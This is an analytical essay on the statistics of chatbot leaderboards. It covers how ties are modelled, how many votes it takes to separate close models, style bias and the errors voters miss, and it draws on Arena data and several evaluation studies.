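| Forced-choice gap | Tie rate, Davidson | Relative to equal models | Tie rate, Rao and Kupper | Relative to equal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 35.0% | 1.00 | 35.0% | 1.00 |
| 50 points | 34.8% | 0.99 | 34.4% | 0.98 |
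| 100 points | 34.1% | 0.97 | 32.6% | 0.93 |
| 200 points | 31.5% | 0.90 | 26.4% | 0.76 |
| 300 points | 27.8% | 0.80 | 19.1% | 0.55 |
| 400 points | 23.6% | 0.68 | 12.6% | 0.36 |

A 100-point gap is large on a modern leaderboard, but it lowers the tie rate by only 1 to 2.5 percentage points. For small gaps, the drop is proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts the drop to about a quarter.

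Percentiles also don't show how wide the gaps were. The ratios that Tang and colleagues measured in the widest tenth correspond to gaps of roughly 125 to 210 points under Davidson's model, or 75 to 130 under Rao and Kupper's. Those sizes are plausible given Scale AI's list of September 2025, where the eight widest gaps among the 78 pairs of models run from 80 to 120 points. If those were forced-choice gaps, Davidson's model would predict a ratio of about 0.98 for that group, and Rao and Kupper's about 0.94. The measured curve is therefore about what one would expect if close models do tie more often, and it can't be used as evidence against that view unless the gaps in points are known.

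The finding about prompts can still be true, since a tie can depend on both the prompt and the gap. It rests on one language model's ratings of 3,000 prompts. The easiest prompts and the most objective ones are probably often the same (a request for the capital of France is both), so the two ratios shouldn't be treated as separate effects.

### Wider gaps, fewer ties

Lee (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about closeness in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, an analysis of how many votes it takes to detect small differences. An appendix covers pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes in Chatbot Arena data. The median tie rate was 11.4 percent across all these pairs and 21.1 percent among those with a preference margin of 10 points or less. Pairs with smaller margins tended to have higher tie rates (correlation −0.575).

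The evidence is weaker than it looks from those figures, because only 34 pairs had enough votes and only six of those were close. The 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from about −0.77 to −0.29 if the pairs are treated as independent. It should be wider, since the same models appear in several pairs, but a correlation of zero still looks unlikely.

Lee's pairs were also much further apart than the models at the top of today's lists. In the median pair, the better model won 82 percent of decisive votes, 32 percentage points above an even split, which is a gap of about 265 Elo points. Three-quarters of the pairs had gaps of about 140 Elo points or more. The curves in the table are steep in that range and almost flat below 100 Elo points. Lee's measurements and those of Tang and colleagues could therefore both be correct, but for different parts of the same curve.

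The drop in ties that Lee found is somewhat steeper than the tie models predict. If both models are set to give 21.1 percent ties at the median margin of the six close pairs, Davidson's predicts about 17 percent at a gap of 265 points among decisive votes, and Rao and Kupper's predicts about 15 percent. The observed median was 11.4 percent. With so few pairs, the difference could be chance, or the lopsided pairs could have had prompts that produced fewer ties.

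The same appendix tests how much the treatment of ties matters. At the 10th percentile of the distribution, the margin was 13.3 points with ties dropped and 10.5 with ties counted as half a win. The second margin is 79 percent of the first, which is what the factor $1-T$ gives at a tie rate of 21 percent. Lee calculates that the smaller margin raises the number of votes needed from 186 to 300. The figure of 300 is too high because the calculation ignores how little scatter ties add. The experimenter would still need 186 decisive votes, or about 236 votes in all if 21 percent were ties.

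Lee also tried counting each tie as a loss for whichever model came first in a fixed order. The margin fell to 9.3 points and the required number of votes rose to 385. This is a reasonable worst case, but it assigns a preference to people who expressed none.

### Ties at random and ties with a known cause

A simulation can show how ties affect a ranking when they are unrelated to how close the outputs are in quality. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) compared five systems that rewrite a text to reverse its emotional tone. A computer scored each rewrite by its overlap with a reference text, and the higher score won. They then turned outcomes into ties at random, raising the probability from 0 to 100 percent in one-point steps and running 1,000 trials at each step. They counted each tie as half a win. With up to half of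 the outcomes tied, the ranking from these comparisons had a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking by average score.

Ties probably did not cause all of the correlation's shortfall from 1. A comparison of six systems from the same benchmark, without added ties, gave a correlation of 0.89. The two rankings measure slightly different things, since a system can win most comparisons narrowly and lose the rest badly.

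Random ties do the least damage to a ranking because they affect close and distant pairs equally, and their only lasting effect is to leave fewer decisive votes. The unusual pairs that Ameli and colleagues found could do more damage, and the simulation doesn't include them. Levtsov and Ustalov note that their result depends on how close the systems are and how many comparisons each pair gets.

In another of their experiments, the cause of the ties is known. Nine programs labelled internet comments as toxic or not toxic, and a comparison was a tie when two programs gave the same label. Every tie therefore meant that both were right or both were wrong. When the programs could only answer yes or no, 88 percent of comparisons were ties.

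Here the half-win rule measures what an evaluator wants to know, which is the difference in accuracy. Let $a$ be the share of comments that only program A labels correctly and $b$ the share that only B labels correctly. A's accuracy exceeds B's by $a-b$, because the comments that both get right cancel out. The half-win margin is $(a-b)/2$, half that difference, however many ties there are.

The most accurate program scored 89.5 percent and the least accurate 75.4 percent. There was no official answer key, so the label that most of the programs chose counted as correct. Half the difference is 7.05 points, equivalent to an Elo gap of 49. The fit to all nine programs gave a gap of 55.

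Dropping the ties would give a much larger gap, and its size would depend on how often the programs disagreed. If they disagreed on 20 percent of comments, the better program would win 85 percent of the decisive comparisons, a gap of about 305 points. If they disagreed on 30 percent, the gap would be about 177 points, with no change in either program's accuracy. Decisive votes alone would badly misstate the true gap here, because the 88 percent of ties are real cases in which choosing one program over the other makes no difference.

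### Four meanings of a tie

People who vote on chatbots don't have an answer key, and a tie from them can mean at least four things.

| Meaning | What the voter perceived | Real difference between the answers | How to find out more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Two answers that did the job | Little or none on this prompt | Harder prompts |
| Both bad | Two answers below the voter's standard | Possibly large | Ask which is less bad |
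| Cannot tell | A difference too small to name a winner | Probably small | A forced choice, and many votes |
| Did not check | No difference, because the voter didn't look for one | Anything from none to very large | Check the answers |

When two models both answer an easy question correctly, the half-win rule is appropriate because they did equally well. Dropping the tie would overstate how much the choice of model matters to people with such questions. A leaderboard that receives many easy prompts will show small gaps because the models perform alike on those prompts.

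A "both are bad" vote depends on a threshold for the quality of each answer, rather than for the difference between them, as a tie does. Chen and colleagues interpret the vote as showing that neither answer, as the voter perceived it, met the voter's standard. A strict voter will reject both answers even if one has a single wrong step and the other is nonsense. If voters become stricter, such votes will increase and the half-win gaps will shrink even if the models stay the same. For example, if "both are bad" rose from 17 to 25 percent of votes, entirely at the expense of decisive votes, and the remaining decisive votes split as before, the half-win margin would fall by an eighth.

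Glenn and David had in mind voters who compared two answers carefully and couldn't choose between them. Ties from these voters carry some information about the gap, since they become rarer as the perceived difference grows.

A voter who looks only at tone and layout may declare a tie even though the two answers give different dosages for a medicine. The threshold models have no term for such oversights and treat the tie as evidence of a small difference in quality.

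Arena's "tie" button covers the first, third and fourth meanings. Scale AI's "both good" and "both bad" buttons make voters say whether the answers were useful, but people who can't tell or didn't check still have to press one of the two. The finding that ties are more common for easy, objective prompts fits the first meaning well. It also fits the fourth, because people may be least inclined to check an answer when the question looks simple. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts but not whether the answers were correct, so their data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

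The difference can be large. Suppose A wins 40 of 100 votes, B wins 25 and 35 are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a lead of about 53 points, while counting only the decisive votes gives about 82. If every tie means both answers were right, 53 points is a fair summary. But suppose the voters didn't check the tied answers, and an expert who does check them finds A's answer better in 25 cases and B's in 10. A then wins 65 of 100, a lead of about 108 points. If the expert instead prefers B in 20 and A in 15, perhaps because A writes fluently but makes more factual errors, the lead shrinks to about 35 points.

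All of these cases produce the same three counts, so no formula for ties can distinguish them. Experts could help distinguish them by checking a random sample of tied battles. With a sample of 400, they could estimate to within about five percentage points how often one answer was clearly better. Checking each battle once would take 20 to 33 hours at the Berkeley students' pace of three to five minutes per battle.

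## How many votes it takes to separate two close models, 2025 to 2026

Voters may notice a difference between two models but cast too few votes to show it. A model with a 10-point lead wins about 51.4 percent of decisive votes, a result that chance alone often produces. The number of votes needed to rule out chance depends on the size of the gap, how many votes are ties, and whether voters compare the two models directly or only with other models.

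### The top of Arena's list in November 2026

The table shows the ten leading models on Arena's text leaderboard in mid-November 2026, with 95 percent intervals. The last column adds their scores from Arena's list of 22 November. (Company, price and score link the rows of the two lists.)

| Model | Score, mid-November | Votes | Possible ranks | Score, 22 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1 to 3 | 1,527 |
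| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1 to 3 | 1,520 |
| Muse Wonder | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1 to 8 | 1,512 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3 to 10 | 1,507 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3 to 10 | 1,504 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3 to 11 | 1,503 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 3 to 14 | 1,502 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 3 to 14 | 1,501 |
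| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,497 ± 4 | 62,675 | 4 to 20 | 1,498 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,497 ± 5 | 26,806 | 4 to 21 | 1,498 |

Two more models, Gemini 4 Neon (1,512) and Claude Fable 5.2 (1,502), joined between the two dates. On the later list, 34 points separate first place from fifteenth, so the leader's expected score against the fifteenth model is about 55 percent. Further down, a model's rank can be very uncertain if it has few votes. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 1,485 points from 3,995 votes and could have ranked anywhere from 9th to 50th.

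### Is the frontier converging?

People often take crowded lists like this one as evidence that the leading models are converging. Expressing the gap as a percentage of the leader's score doesn't test this, because the score's zero point is arbitrary.

The gaps in points are more useful. An unofficial copy of Arena's table, dated 5 December 2025, allows a rough comparison with the list from mid-November 2026.

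| Distance from first place | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Second model | 10 points | 4 points |
| Ninth model | 43 points | 29 points |
| Best model of the second company | 10 points | 15 points |
| Best model of the third company | 20 points | 19 points |
| Best model of the fourth company | 34 points | 39 points |

The ninth model has moved closer to the leader, but the leading companies are about as far apart as they were. The number of models on the list grew from 280 to 427 in that time, and companies now enter several versions of their best models. Six of the top ten on 22 November came from Anthropic. With more entries near the top, ninth place gets closer to first even if no company catches up. The 14-point fall in that gap is also barely larger than its margin of error of about 13 points.

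The gap between the top two models shows no clear trend. It was 5 points on LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* in the second half of 2025, 10 points that December, and 4 and then 7 points in November 2026. OpenAI's best model was 34 points behind the leader on this list in December 2025 and 41 points behind in mid-November 2026, even though Arena had added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 11 September.

Anthropic's models provide better evidence of a standstill within one company. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models. The two are one point apart on Arena, and the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2 are level with them. Either the later models are no better at everyday chat, or voters don't notice the improvement.

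### Lee's formula

Lee gives a simple formula for the number of decisive votes in a direct comparison. Suppose that the better model's true win rate is above 50 percent by a preference margin of $\delta$. After $n$ votes, the observed win rate has a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. A test at the 5 percent level finds a difference if the observed margin is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to succeed 90 percent of the time, which statisticians call 90 percent power, the true margin has to be another 1.28 standard errors beyond that. So it must equal about 3.24 standard errors, which gives

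$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}.$$

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes.

| Rating gap among decisive votes | Preference margin | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 14.0 percentage points | 130 |
| 50 points | 7.1 percentage points | 510 |
| 20 points | 2.9 percentage points | 3,200 |
| 10 points | 1.4 percentage points | 12,700 |
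| 5 points | 0.7 percentage points | 50,700 |

Lee treats 500 votes as a typical limit for a pair of models on Arena. With 500 decisive votes and a true gap of 10 points, the test would show a significant difference only about 10 percent of the time, and about one in twenty of those significant results would put the wrong model ahead. With so few votes, only a measured gap of at least 30 points is significant, so every significant result would overstate the true gap at least threefold.

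Lee suggests collecting 30 to 100 votes first to estimate the margin. In one of the paper's examples, a model wins 56 percent of 50 votes, and the formula gives 731 as the number of votes needed. But with 50 votes, the 95 percent interval for the win rate runs from 42 to 70 percent. At the top of that range, about 70 votes would be enough, while at 50 percent the models are tied and no number of votes would separate them. A pilot this small can identify a very lopsided pair, but it can't establish how many votes a close pair needs.

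### Errors that votes share

The formula assumes that each vote is independent of the others. Lee also works out what happens if they share some error, so that any two votes have a small correlation $\rho$. If $n_0$ independent votes would be enough, the number of correlated votes needed is

$$\frac{n_0(1-\rho)}{1 - n_0\rho}.$$

When $n_0\rho$ reaches 1, no number of votes is enough. For a margin of 5 percentage points, $n_0$ is 1,051. A correlation of $\rho = 0.0001$ raises the number of votes needed to 1,174, and with $\rho = 0.001$ more votes can't separate the models.

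Correlation between votes is a much bigger problem for a 10-point gap, which takes 12,700 independent votes to detect. With a correlation of even 0.0001, no number of votes would be enough. That correlation corresponds to a shared error of about half a percentage point in the win rate, which could come from a burst of votes by one model's fans or from a month with unusually many coding prompts.

Lee tested the Arena data for correlation only between votes on the same prompt and found almost none. But more than 99.9 percent of prompts had just one vote for a given pair of models, so there was almost nothing to compare. The test also couldn't have detected an error common to all prompts.

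### A displayed gap of 10 points

The number of votes needed to detect a 10-point gap also depends on how the leaderboard treats ties. Suppose 35 percent of the votes in direct comparisons between two models are ties.

| What the 10 points refer to | Decisive votes needed | All votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison without ties | 12,700 | 12,700 |
| The half-win rule, with 35 percent ties | 5,400 | 8,300 |
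| Decisive votes only, with 35 percent ties | 12,700 | 19,500 |

The half-win rule needs the fewest votes because it shrinks the displayed gap. A displayed margin of 1.44 percentage points, or about 10 Elo points, corresponds to a margin of 2.21 percentage points among decisive votes, or about 15 Elo points, and the larger margin is easier to detect. Lee's formula gives 5,400 decisive votes for that margin, or 8,300 votes in all if 65% are decisive.

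A tie rate of 35 percent is probably too high for the models now at the top. In Arena's list without ties, each of the top ten models has 23 to 26 percent fewer votes. If 25 percent of votes are ties, separating two models with a displayed gap of 10 points takes about 9,500 votes in a direct comparison. The 7-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon on 22 November would take about 19,400.

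### Votes against shared opponents

Two particular models rarely meet thousands of times on Arena, so most of the leaderboard's evidence about Carbon and Argon comes from their battles with other models. If results against a third model put Carbon 30 points above it and Argon 23 points above it, the Bradley-Terry model puts Carbon 7 points ahead of Argon, even if the two have never met.

Indirect evidence is weaker because the estimated gap contains the random errors of two comparisons. If all the models are close in strength, $n$ decisive votes in a direct comparison give the estimated gap a variance of $4/n$ on the log-odds scale. If the same $n$ votes are split evenly between Carbon against the third model and Argon against the third model, each comparison has a variance of $8/n$. The estimated gap between Carbon and Argon then has a variance of $16/n$, so an indirect comparison needs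 four times as many votes to be as precise as a direct one.

Separating two models with a displayed gap of 10 points and 35 percent ties would take about 16,500 votes for each model, or 33,000 in all, instead of 8,300 direct votes. For the 7-point gap between Carbon and Argon, with 25 percent ties, each model would need about 39,000 votes, and Carbon had 4,273 in mid-November.

Shared opponents still save many votes on a long list, because every battle improves the ratings of both models in it. Arena's list has 427 models, which form 90,951 pairs, so giving each pair its own 8,300 votes would take about 755 million votes. About 3.5 million would be enough to give each model 16,500 votes against a mix of opponents, and Arena has over 9 million. But those votes are spread unevenly, and new models start with none.

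A battle between models 200 points apart carries only about 73 percent as much information as an even one. The saving from indirect comparisons also depends on odds multiplying. If Carbon did unusually well against weak models for some reason that doesn't apply to Argon, the indirect estimate of their gap would be wrong no matter how many votes there were.

If the errors in two models' ratings are roughly independent, a reader can estimate the half-width of the interval for the gap by squaring the half-widths of the two published intervals, adding the squares and taking the square root. For Carbon and Argon in mid-November, this gives a gap of 4 points, plus or minus 11.

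Argon led Meta's Muse Wonder by 11 points, plus or minus 8, which is a significant difference for a single pair. But their individual intervals just touch, at 1,517 points, and Arena counts the two models as tied.

This strictness is useful to someone who scans the whole list for differences. The top ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, separate tests at the 5 percent level would show about two false differences. A lead as large as Argon's over Muse Wonder would occur by chance about once in 170 tests, which is too often to remain significant after correcting for 45 comparisons. A buyer who had decided in advance to compare only these two models could reasonably treat Argon as the one voters prefer.

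### Which prompts the votes come from

In Lee's Arena data, six of the 34 model pairs (17.6 percent) were close. Their median margin was 7.2 percentage points, which takes about 506 votes to detect.

The data are from 2023, and near-ties are much more common now. A margin of 10 percentage points corresponds to about 70 Elo points, and on Arena's mid-November list without ties, the top 49 models are all within 70 points of each other.

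The problem remains when voters can test the answers. On BigCodeArena, where people can run two models' code before voting, 27 of 66 pairs had margins of 10 points or less. Lee included pairs with as few as ten decisive votes, so many of the individual margins are very rough.

Better prompts might reduce the number of votes needed. Lee compared Arena with MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of prompts chosen by researchers. For each pair of models, Lee measured how much the win rate varied between prompts. The variance was 1.5 times as large on Arena (0.102) as on MT-Bench (0.066). Lee concluded that a curated set makes differences easier to detect because the better model wins more consistently.

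Part of that contrast comes from how the two sites collect votes. Nearly every Arena prompt had only one vote per pair, so its win rate was either 0 or 100 percent, and disagreement between voters counted as variation between prompts. On MT-Bench, several people judged the same prompt, so Lee could report their disagreement separately, as 0.015. Adding that back to the variation between prompts gives 0.081, and the ratio falls to about 1.3.

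Lee's other comparisons of MT-Bench and Arena gave mixed results. With 50 votes, the typical MT-Bench result was 6.6 standard errors from an even split, compared with 3.9 on Arena. But near-ties were about as common on MT-Bench, at 3 of 15 pairs, and the median margin was slightly smaller.

Lee proves that moving a fixed budget of votes to the most revealing prompts can't help much when the difference between two models is spread thinly over all kinds of prompts. The information in a vote grows with the square of the margin, so if every kind of prompt has a margin of 2 percentage points, a vote gives the same information on any of them.

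Moving votes toward one kind of prompt does help when the difference between the models is concentrated there. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of prompts, and one model leads by 20 points on legal questions while the two are even on the other nine. The overall margin is 2 points, which takes about 6,600 votes to detect. An evaluator who collected 66 votes on each kind of prompt, then another 66 on the kind with the largest margin, would probably find the difference with about 730 votes in total.

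Lee tried this two-stage method on existing votes. On Arena, where Lee had to group prompts by broad features such as language, it brought no average gain. On MT-Bench, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7 to 8.1 percent. Even when the method works, the result applies only to the selected prompts. The evaluator in the example would learn that one model is better at legal questions, but a user who seldom asks them would gain little from choosing that model.

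### No difference found, or shown to be equivalent

Lee argues that evaluators often mistake a shortage of votes for evidence that two models are equally good. As in the taste tests, they can show equivalence only if the data rule out every gap larger than a limit chosen in advance.

The measured gap between Carbon and Argon is 4 Elo points, plus or minus 11, which is well inside a limit of 35 points, so they pass. They would fail with a limit of 10 points, even though nobody has shown that they differ.

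Two models can also be measurably different and still count as equivalent. Carbon led Claude Opus 4.6 by 23 points in mid-November, with an interval from about 13 to 33. The interval excludes zero, so voters did prefer Carbon, but by less than the limit for equivalence.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) directly tested ten AI systems for equivalence. Forty-seven volunteers each put the same 62 questions to all ten systems. Without seeing which system had written each answer, they then rated it from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it matched a reference answer that experts had prepared.

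Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash about 3.0. The other eight systems, including ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, all averaged between 1.8 and 1.9. Aledhari and colleagues converted the ratings to a percentage scale, on which one rating point equals 25 percentage points. They report that all 28 pairs among the eight systems were equivalent within their limit of 5 percentage points, and 24 were equivalent within 3 percentage points.

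The paper names Welch's test, which treats the ratings of two systems as unrelated samples. Under that test, the widest pairs, which are 2.9 points apart, would narrowly fail to qualify as equivalent within the 5-point limit, with a p-value of about 0.06. A paired test compares two systems question by question, which suits this design better because all the systems answered the same questions. Under a paired test, the widest pairs would easily qualify within the 5-point limit, and about 24 pairs would be equivalent under the 3-point limit, so the reported results look more like those of a paired test.

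Some of the equivalent systems probably still differ slightly. When Aledhari and colleagues repeatedly redrew the questions at random, Llama 4 Maverick ranked third of the ten systems in 91 percent of the draws, and Mistral Medium 3.1 ranked fourth in 87 percent. Their small leads over most of the others are probably real, at least on questions like these.

A larger problem is that the eight systems score near the bottom of the scale. An answer rated 2 can lose only one more point, however bad it is. The systems' scores are also bunched together. Llama's scores had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across questions, compared with 18 for Claude and 26 for Gemini. Scores near the end of a scale would produce this pattern, but eight systems with similar weaknesses could too.

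Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer can lose points for differing from the reference in structure or emphasis. A low rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean a bad answer, and eight systems could get the same low score for different reasons.

Two of the eight, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, ran the same underlying model, GPT-5.2, and their scores differed by only half a percentage point. This suggests the ratings are consistent, but a scale that can't distinguish between bad systems would also give two different ones the same score.

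Arena's voters do separate some of these systems. In the study, Llama 4 Maverick was equivalent to DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored slightly better. On Arena's mid-November list, DeepSeek-V3.2 was about 98 points ahead, which gives it an expected score of 64 percent against Llama 4 Maverick. The study and Arena used different prompts and asked judges different questions, and the study used the companies' own websites, where the systems may behave differently. Even so, equivalence on the study's rating scale doesn't imply that users have no preference.

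Researchers could easily test the scale by adding serious factual errors to some of the low-rated answers and having new volunteers rate both versions. If the ratings hardly changed, the scale would be too compressed at the bottom to show that two systems are equivalent.

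## Differences that voters do not see, 2025 to 2026

With enough votes, a leaderboard can separate any two models whose answers differ in average perceived quality. Real quality does not appear in the formula. Write $g(q)$ for the average perceived quality of answers whose real quality is $q$, and $\sigma$ for the judge noise. Thurstone's Case V then becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g(q_A) - g(q_B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

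Votes can reveal this fraction, but not the shape of $g$. If voters can't tell a very good answer from a better one, $g$ levels off, or saturates, and perceived quality stops rising even as real quality improves.

The table below uses an invented curve, $g(q) = 1 - e^{-q}$, and judge noise of 0.25. Each new model is one unit better than the last.

| Real quality, old and new model | Gain in perceived quality | Rating gap | Decisive votes needed |
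|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.233 | 186 points | 44 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.086 | 67 points | 290 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.031 | 25 points | 2,100 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.012 | 9 points | 15,400 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.004 | 3 points | 114,000 |

Towards the bottom, each step takes about seven times as many votes as the one before. If the curve were completely flat, no number of votes would be enough. The votes alone also wouldn't show whether the improvements were equal or shrinking, because a straight line for $g$ combined with ever smaller gains in real quality would produce the same win rates.

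A tie model can't measure a difference that voters do not see. All three models from 1960 to 1970 estimate the perceived difference, and voters perceive none on the flat part of the curve.

Voters can also mistake something else, such as a confident tone, for quality. Their votes may then rank the worse model first, and collecting more votes narrows the confidence interval around the wrong gap.

### Errors in 2 and 6 percent of answers

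Suppose model A makes an error in 2 percent of its answers and model B in 6 percent. Voters notice a quarter of the errors and judge on nothing else, so they notice an error in 0.5 percent of A's answers and 1.5 percent of B's. In 1.49 percent of battles they see an error only in B's answer and vote for A. In 0.49 percent they see one only in A's answer and vote for B. In the remaining 98 percent they have no reason to prefer either.

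If voters guess in those cases, A's win rate is

$$0.0149 + \frac{0.9802}{2} = 50.5\%,$$

a gap of about 3.5 points. By Lee's formula, detecting it takes about 105,000 votes. Voters who noticed every error would produce a gap of 14 points, and 6,600 votes would be enough. Noticing only a quarter of the errors cuts the margin to a quarter and so multiplies the votes needed by 16.

Now suppose voters call a tie when they notice nothing. The half-win rule still gives A 50.5 percent and a gap of 3.5 points. But the decisive votes favour A by three to one, a gap of about 193 points. Some 41 decisive votes would reveal a lead that large, and voters would cast about 2,100 votes in all to supply them. (The half-win rule would detect the difference about as quickly, since ties add almost no scatter. It would just display it as 3.5 points.)

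| Share of errors noticed | Gap if voters guess | Votes needed | Gap among decisive votes if they call ties | Votes needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 points | 6,600 | 198 points | 510 |
| 25% | 3.5 points | 105,000 | 193 points | 2,100 |
| 5% | 0.7 points | 2.6 million | 191 points | 10,500 |
| 0% | 0 | no number is enough | no decisive votes | no number is enough |

The gap among decisive votes hardly changes with the share of errors voters notice, because that share affects both models and nearly cancels out. The gap depends mainly on the ratio of the error rates, 6 to 2, which alone corresponds to 191 points. So a tie button can recover a lot of information from inattentive voters, provided they notice some errors and press the button whenever they notice none.

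### Style votes and false alarms

Voters pick a winner in only 2 percent of the example's votes, compared with about 64 percent of the Arena votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied. Unless real voters notice errors far more often than voters in the example do, most decisive votes must be caused by something other than a noticed error.

Some voters who notice no error may pick the answer whose style they prefer instead of calling a tie. Voters may also raise a false alarm by mistaking a correct statement for an error. The table shows how each affects the 193-point gap, assuming that a fifth of the voters who notice no error choose by style.

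| What voters do besides noticing a quarter of errors | Gap among decisive votes |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | A leads by 193 points |
| A fifth of ties become style votes, split evenly | A leads by 16 points |
| The same, but 55 percent of style votes go to B | B leads by 15 points |
| False alarms on 2 percent of correct answers from both models | A leads by 57 points |
| False alarms on 3 percent of A's correct answers and 2 percent of B's | B leads by 3 points |

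Style votes outnumber error votes by about ten to one here, so A's lead disappears if B wins just 52.6 percent of the style votes. If B wins 55 percent of them, about 25,000 votes would probably be enough to show a significant lead for B, even though it makes three times as many errors. False alarms distort the result in a similar way, and they could easily be more common for the better model if it states more true things that sound wrong.

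Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, measured how votes vary with style on Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. They added differences in formatting, length, vocabulary and sentence structure to a Bradley-Terry model fitted to 127,092 decisive votes. Answers with more bold text or a more varied vocabulary won more often. A difference of one standard deviation in bold text went with 11 percent higher odds of winning, or about 18 Elo points, and the same difference in vocabulary went with 17 percent higher odds, or about 27 points. Gaps between neighbouring models at the top of Arena's list are smaller than either figure.

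Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. The new ranking did not agree better with tests that don't depend on votes, although one would expect it to if the adjustment removed only bias. Among 38 models that also appear in the Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. The first drop is well within the range of chance.

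Better models may also organise their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality along with the bias. Zilinskas and colleagues say they can't determine this from their data, and that it would take an experiment that changes the presentation while keeping the content fixed. They found that bold text mattered less when the user had written more than one message before voting. The increase in odds fell from 16 to 3 percent, while the figure for vocabulary barely changed. People who have spent longer with the answers may pay less attention to formatting, but users decide when to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

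Even an adjustment that completely removed the effect of style on votes would not solve the problem in the example, because the votes would still not reflect errors that nobody noticed.

### What experts catch

In a doctoral thesis summarised in UMass Amherst's *PhD Thesis Defense*, Yixiao Song compared experts' and crowd workers' judgments of long answers in seven fields, including history, economics and biology. The crowd workers often missed factual errors that the experts reliably found, and tended to favour surface qualities such as conciseness. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all ten domain experts who judged a system that answers questions about research papers brought up incorrect answers unprompted. Some of the errors they described, such as confusing two technical concepts, are hard to notice without training in the field.

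*Search Arena* (2025) gives a rough measure of how far voters and experts agree. Three experts judged 100 battles between AI models with web search. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the user's vote 68 percent of the time, where coin flips would give 50 percent. If the experts were always right, and voters matched them at the same rate whichever model was better, an expert win rate of 60 percent would turn into

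$$0.6 \times 0.68 + 0.4 \times 0.32 = 53.6\%$$

among voters. The gap would shrink from 70 points to 25.

That is probably too pessimistic about the voters. The sampling uncertainty is at least nine percentage points either way, and *Search Arena* treats votes as personal preferences, which an expert has no special authority to overrule.

Experts also make mistakes. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) cites a study of factual consistency in which Honovich and colleagues examined 80 examples that their three best automatic measures had all misclassified. The human label was wrong in 35 of them. An evaluator who treats expert labels as the truth will therefore blame the crowd for some of the experts' errors, especially in the hardest cases.

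Benchmarks can compare models without an expert panel. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) grouped benchmark results into skills and found that the combined skill score had a correlation of 0.73 with Arena ratings. Factual precision and deep reasoning were only weakly related to the ratings, which the paper attributes to voters' taste for fluency, brevity and apparent confidence. Skill with long documents was also weakly related, but the paper's explanation is that Arena's users rarely bring long documents, so voters have little chance to reward it. The same could be partly true of deep reasoning, if users rarely pose problems that require it.

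### Arena Expert

Arena can change the mix of prompts without recruiting new judges. In November 2025 it introduced Arena Expert, a ranking based only on the prompts that show the deepest reasoning and the most specific knowledge. Arena says these make up 5.5 percent of all prompts, compared with about a third for its older list of hard prompts.

The gap between some pairs of models differed greatly between general and expert prompts. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which uses data from 1 December 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points on general prompts (1,465 to 1,460). On expert prompts, Opus led by 105 points (1,545 to 1,440), equivalent to a win rate of about 65 percent.

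LMArena picked this pair to illustrate the point, and Opus 4.5 was the most extreme of the 139 models in the analysis. Models that work through a problem before answering gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while the others lost a median of 9. Google's small open Gemma models lost between 33 and 70 points. Expert prompts make up only 5.5 percent of the total, so confidence intervals should be roughly four times as wide as on the full list. A shift of 10 or 20 points for a single model may well be luck, but a gap of 105 points between two models is almost certainly too large to be explained that way.

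Grok's 5-point lead over Opus reverses among expert voters, and lower judge noise alone does not explain why. If experts differed from ordinary voters only in seeing differences more reliably, every gap would have grown and none would have changed sign. Grok's lead might have become 10 points, for example. Either Opus really is better on expert prompts and Grok slightly better on the rest, or expert voters reward different things.

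The published scores can't distinguish these explanations because the person who writes a prompt also votes on the answers, so harder prompts come with different judges. Arena also infers voters' expertise from their prompts instead of testing it. Arena could learn more by showing the same pairs of answers to people who don't write expert prompts. The prompts would explain the gap if these people also favoured Opus by 105 points, while the expert voters' knowledge or taste would explain it if they split evenly.

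### Arena's factuality ranking

On 14 July 2026 Arena began checking answers directly. Its factuality system picks battles at random and extracts from both answers the claims that someone could verify on the web. AI agents with search tools then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the battle, and a larger difference counts as a stronger win.

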